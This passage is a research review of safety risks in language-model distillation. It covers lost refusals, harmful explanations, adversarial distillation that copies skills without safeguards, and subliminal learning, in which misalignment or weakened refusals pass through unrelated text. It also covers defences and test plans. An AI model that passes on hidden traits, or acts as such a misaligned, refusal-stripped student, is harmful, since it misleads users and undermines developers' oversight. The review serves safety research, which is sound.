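The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of distillation itself, because the models differ in more than one step of training. For example, DeepSeek's smallest distilled model started from a mathematics model, whereas the baseline it was compared with was an instruction-tuned model. The mathematics model may not have refused harmful requests even before distillation.

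The group labels are also misleading, because the SFT group includes s1.1, an off-policy student that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The SFT group refused 83% of the harmless ethics questions, and its toxicity score was about twice the distilled group's. Models trained with reinforcement learning gave stereotyped answers even more often than the distilled ones (14.4% under neutral instructions), but at least one of them had started from a distilled DeepSeek model.

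A distilled model can also give a harmful explanation for a correct answer. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a question requires recognising differences between demographic groups. They gave the teacher the correct label and trained the student to copy the short explanation it wrote. In one example, a Catholic diocese asks whether it may favour Catholic candidates for director of religious education. The original model wrongly said that religion should not matter. The distilled student correctly said that religion could matter, but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding.

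Pan and colleagues then used a toxicity classifier and a judge model to find explanations that had become more harmful. The teacher rewrote those explanations, and the student trained on them together with the original data. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 39.0% before training to 68.8% at the end, and this repair cut the number of cases with more harmful explanations by 72.6%. On 280 open-ended questions, the refusal rate fell from 34.3% to 3.0%.

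The 72.6% may be partly due to the student having seen the test prompts in training. As Pan and colleagues describe the procedure, they looked for harmful explanations on those prompts and then trained the student on the repaired explanations. This objection applies less to the accuracy gain, since accuracy had already reached 68.2% before the repair.

### Skills without the teacher's safeguards

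A student can also be dangerous because of the capabilities it has learned. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) points out in *Adversarial Distillation* that people can copy a model's capabilities without copying its safety measures. Many of those measures are outside the model, such as classifiers that check requests and answers, or closing the accounts of people who misuse the service. Training on the model's text doesn't copy these measures. If the text consists only of answers to harmless coding questions, it also contains few refusals for the student to learn from.

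OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post from November 2026, describes an internal study of how cybersecurity skills transfer. OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained student and used the teacher's work on programming and defensive security. One version of the student learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a user normally sees. The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning.

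After SFT, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, but further reinforcement learning removed much of this advantage. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), that student then led only with the largest amount of compute tested, while the student trained on visible content led with smaller amounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* clarifies that this compute was used while answering, not while training.

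OpenAI thinks the results suggest that protecting exact reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. This interpretation is reasonable for student models with a lot of compute, but the other results suggest that visible text can be just as good a source of training data. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models. The claim that the student lacks safeguards is based on how distillation works. It does not come from this experiment, which compared skill and did not test refusals.

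### Is off-policy training to blame?

A study needs two controls to answer this. Fine-tuning on the same prompts without a teacher would show whether the teacher matters. On-policy distillation with the same prompts and teacher would show whether the source of the text matters.

Only Budathoki and colleagues clearly include the first control, and their results suggest that much of the damage occurs even without a teacher. This fits earlier work, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on harmless human-written data weakened safety. But the student did not write Dolly's human-written answers either, so the control cannot separate the effect of off-policy text from that of fine-tuning in general.

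None of these studies reports the second control in its main results. SafeSteer has only an on-policy version. Pathmanathan and Huang use reinforcement learning after SFT, with a different objective. OpenAI's comparison varies how much of the teacher's reasoning the student receives, and both versions begin with SFT on the teacher's text.

Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting to distance from the original model, which is a reason to expect on-policy training to preserve refusals better. However, low learning rates removed much of the forgetting in other experiments, and nobody has run the full comparison for refusals. That would mean measuring safety at equal gains on the target task, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method.

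For skills without safeguards, the source of the text probably matters less. An on-policy student would not inherit the teacher's classifiers either.

### A test plan

The developer should run every test on the original student first, then on the distilled one, with the same prompts, settings and judge. Without the first run, the developer can't tell whether distillation removed a refusal or the student never refused that prompt.

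| Test | Prompts | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Direct harmful requests, and requests rewritten to get around refusals | More unsafe answers |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that mention dangerous or sensitive subjects | More refusals or empty answers |
| Languages | The same requests in common and less common languages, some absent from training | A rise in any one language, even if the average is stable |
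| Template | The same requests in the exact deployed template and, for open weights, as plain text | Safe answers in only one format |
| Bias and privacy | Questions about groups and personal details, with explanations | Correct answers with harmful reasons, or leaked details |

The language test should count safe, unsafe and unintelligible answers separately. In Swahili and Javanese, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen student gave fewer unintelligible answers after training, but more unsafe ones. Testing only in English would have missed most of the problem in one set of Llama responses, where GPT-4o judged 9 of 314 English answers and 52 of 315 Italian answers unsafe.

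A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a large change in safety behaviour but not a small one. If unsafe answers rise from 5% to 8%, that is nine more out of 300, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts it is 30 more, which is less likely to be chance. Because both models answer the same prompts, the developer can also count changes in each direction. If 50 of the 1,000 answers went from safe to unsafe and 20 went the other way, the unsafe rate rose by only three points, but the 50 new failures show which subjects or languages need attention. Sampling several answers per prompt helps to separate these changes from random variation in each model's answers.

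People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, especially in languages where the judge may be weak. If refusals have fallen, the developer should next train another copy of the original student on the same prompts, using answers the student wrote before distillation. If that copy stays safe at the same learning rate, the teacher's text is the likely cause, and the developer can start by removing boundary responses. If the copy also becomes less safe, the training settings or the template are more likely causes.

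## Checking for hidden teacher traits

A student can pick up traits from its teacher even when the training text seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a teacher prompted to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The Spanish-speaking teacher's habit, by contrast, was visible in the text.

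### The number experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models:

1. A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes every response that is badly formatted or contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
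3. A copy of the original model trains on 10,000 of the remaining responses with SFT, without seeing the prompt about the animal.
4. The student answers 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

Cloud and colleagues found strong trait transfer in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only four animal preferences transferred in Qwen2.5-7B. Code and written reasoning could also carry traits, and a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, could pass on its misalignment.

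One control is a student trained on numbers that the same model generated under a neutral prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that this student's activations barely moved in the direction associated with the trait. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across responses, which sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. Transfer in that model therefore depended on the order of the numbers as well as on which numbers the teacher favoured.

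The effect is sensitive to training settings. The next table shows how often Nief and colleagues' Qwen student mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The original model mentioned them 8.9% of the time. A higher LoRA rank lets training change the weights in more independent directions.

| LoRA rank | Tested with the training system prompt (%) | Tested with no system prompt (%) |
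|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 |

Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found none in three models. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later reported transfer after training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters, so transfer does not always require LoRA.

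### Why unrelated text can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for a teacher and student that start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument. Let $\Delta\theta_T$ be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights at $\theta_0$. If the change is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta_T$. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by

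$$\delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta\theta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \delta\theta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta\theta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change. The choice of prompts affects $J$ but not the sign, so the text can be about anything. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step on some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise that loss, even though the student is never trained on the teacher's training data.

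Suppose a model has two weights, and its output on an unrelated prompt depends on their sum. The teacher's training raised the first weight by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, so its output rose by 0.4. Training the student to match that output raises both of its weights equally, by 0.2 each. Both weights move in the same direction as the teacher's, though not by the same amounts. If the teacher's training had instead raised one weight by 0.3 and lowered the other by 0.3, its output would not have changed, and the student would learn nothing from this prompt.

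The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights and that the changes to those weights are small. If the starting weights differ, the gap between the outputs also reflects every other difference between the models, so the student's step may go in a different direction from the teacher's change. The theorem covers only one step, and moving in the direction of the teacher's overall change does not guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait.

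Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning over many training steps. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only three unused outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by chance. The gradients for matching the teacher and for recognising digits were almost at right angles (mean cosine similarity 0.0075), but their similarity was positive in 78% of steps. Removing the part of each update that aligned with the digit-recognition gradient cut accuracy to 10%, strong evidence that this small alignment caused the transfer.

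Shared weights are not always enough for a student to pick up a teacher's hidden trait. The trait also has to affect the outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to recognise digits correctly but confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only the digit outputs. A narrow network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while convolutional networks passed on almost none.

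### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between different base models. Tang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with the open model families Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

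| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because the other pairs had different weights by the time distillation began. Transfer was much weaker in those pairs but still occurred. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, 5,010 students beat every control, far more than the few hundred expected by chance. This is consistent with the theorem, whose condition is sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The strongest Pythia results between different models often came from long training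 that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation may transfer less.

Numbers are also a limited way to pass traits between models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can transfer when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

### Which tokens carry the trait

Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of hidden traits to a small set of "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Nief and colleagues report that leaving these tokens out of the loss eliminated the transfer.

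In some models, much of the transfer comes from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn to match how often each one came first in the teacher's responses. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a single vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. This explains how the trait gets from the numbers into the student's behaviour, and the divergence tokens show where in the text the signal lies.

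### How much lost refusal behaviour passes to the student

Animal preferences are harmless, so König, Kazmi and colleagues tested whether weakened refusals also pass from teacher to student in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026). They weakened each teacher's refusals by subtracting, at five strengths, its refusal direction from its activations. The teachers then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and students from the same base model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts.

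The transfer ratio is the increase in the student's attack success rate over the control's, divided by the teacher's own increase:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control student}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{original teacher}}$$

The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It leaves out the weakest setting, which barely changed either teacher.

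| Strength | Llama-2-7B teacher (%) | Qwen2.5-7B teacher (%) | Llama student (%) | Qwen student (%) | Llama $\tau$ | Qwen $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen student became steadily less safe as its teacher lost them. Training on ordinary data can weaken refusals by itself, but based on the control, that explains only a few of the unsafe answers here.

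König and colleagues did not rule out two explanations. They did not try subtracting a random direction, so some of the damage could come from disturbing the teacher in general. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers to the harmful requests were garbled. The researchers also removed only repetitive or failed answers from the training data, so the remaining answers may have differed visibly from the control's, for example by containing fewer warnings.

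### On-policy distillation also transfers traits

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy training in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*. They trained teachers to give bad advice or criticism in medicine or sport. Students from the same original model then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. For off-policy training on general prompts, another model removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text. Each method used the same number of updates and its own best learning rate.

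The table gives the share of coherent but misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B students. The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

| Training method | General prompts (%) | Mathematics prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Soft targets on teacher text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

(Askin and colleagues also report 28.0 for soft targets on mathematics.)

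On general prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT and slightly less than soft targets. On mathematics, it passed on about as much as SFT. The comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the text, because the on-policy version used reverse KL on sampled tokens and the soft-target version used forward KL over the full vocabulary. Still, it shows that training on student-written text does not reliably protect against misalignment. Removing misaligned answers from the student's own text did not help either.

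The teacher's scores affected the student's misalignment more than the source of the text did. When a Qwen student learned from a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring, its misalignment rate was 52.8% if it trained on that teacher's text and 51.7% if it trained on text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. With the sports model as teacher, the rates were 12.8% on the medical model's text and 16.4% on the sports model's text. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students back close to their original behaviour under all three methods.

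Tang and colleagues also found on-policy transfer across base models, with a preference for bears passing between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of the signal was direct, because the teacher could give "bear" a higher probability even where the student had written something else. When they compared teacher and student on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

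### Defences

Most defences require the developer to know the trait. One masks the divergence tokens, and another removes the trait's vector from the activations. Inoculation prompting adds the instruction that caused the trait to the student's training prompts, to make the student less likely to learn the trait as a general habit. Liminal training works without knowledge of the trait, by keeping the student close to its original outputs early in training. It helped in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment the student still reached 49% accuracy.

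Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to find an unknown trait. The developer has the teacher write datasets for several different tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. A hidden trait should change every copy by a similar amount, while useful skills should vary with the task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ measures how the changes vary across datasets, the estimated trait direction is

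$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

For example, suppose one direction changes by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 in three copies, and another by 1, 5 and 9. Dividing each direction's mean change by its variance gives 300 for the first and 0.47 for the second, so the first dominates despite its smaller mean. The developer can exaggerate the first direction to see what the model starts talking about, then remove it.

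This worked for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B with almost no drop in task performance. But the formula always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, and it can miss traits that affect some tasks much more than others.

### Using distillation to remove an ability

Distillation can also avoid passing on a teacher's unwanted abilities. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" to suppress a dangerous skill in a model, but a little fine-tuning usually restores it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the skill is much harder to restore in a new student trained on that model's outputs after unlearning.

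Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. They trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. The two models' outputs became nearly identical, but the first model still relearned Korean quickly. A student with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. Students of models with suppressed Korean also resisted relearning it, and students in a similar test with multiplication and division resisted relearning too.

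Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial reset, called UNDO:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to erase, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the student keeps 40% of each weight's value and adds a little noise. It then learns to match the suppressed model's soft targets on ordinary pretraining text. A larger $\alpha$ made relearning harder but required more training.

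At their strongest, models treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The results were less clear when the aim was to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suggest that they trained too little, using only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

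Starting weights explain much of the difference between these results and subliminal learning, in which students gain traits that the text does not show. In subliminal learning, the student usually starts from the same weights as the teacher, so small differences in the teacher's output can push the student towards the teacher's change. A randomly initialized student does not share those weights, and the suppressed model's outputs contain little Korean for it to learn from. Another difference is that a preference for wolves is a small change to an existing model, while Korean took a billion tokens to learn.

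Size cannot be the whole explanation, because *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can even learn a new skill from unrelated text, in this case predicting the outputs of a random neural network with 420 parameters. Resetting the weights also does not guarantee protection against small traits, because Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between different models.

### Practical checks

It helps to **trace the teacher's lineage** by recording its base model, later fine-tuning and the system prompt it had while writing the data. The risk of passing on hidden traits is highest when the teacher and student come from the same checkpoint. Testing the teacher for unwanted traits is useful but not sufficient, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees.

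Two control students can help show whether a teacher has passed on a hidden trait. The first starts from the same base as the main student but learns from an unmodified teacher on the same prompts. The second starts from a different base and learns from the suspect teacher. Suppose the main student gives unsafe answers to 25 of 100 harmful requests, the first control to 2 and the second to 3, and both bases gave about 2 before training. This would suggest a hidden trait that depends on shared weights, so a teacher can have a hidden trait even when the second control stays safe. If the second control also becomes unsafe, the text may contain visible bad behaviour, or the trait may have passed between models with different bases.

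Data filters are still worth using against visible problems, but the student also needs behavioural tests on subjects far from its training text. These tests should use the exact system prompt planned for deployment and then be repeated with other prompts, because the wolf preference nearly disappeared when the prompt changed. They should also cover related behaviours, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can strengthen similar traits in the student.
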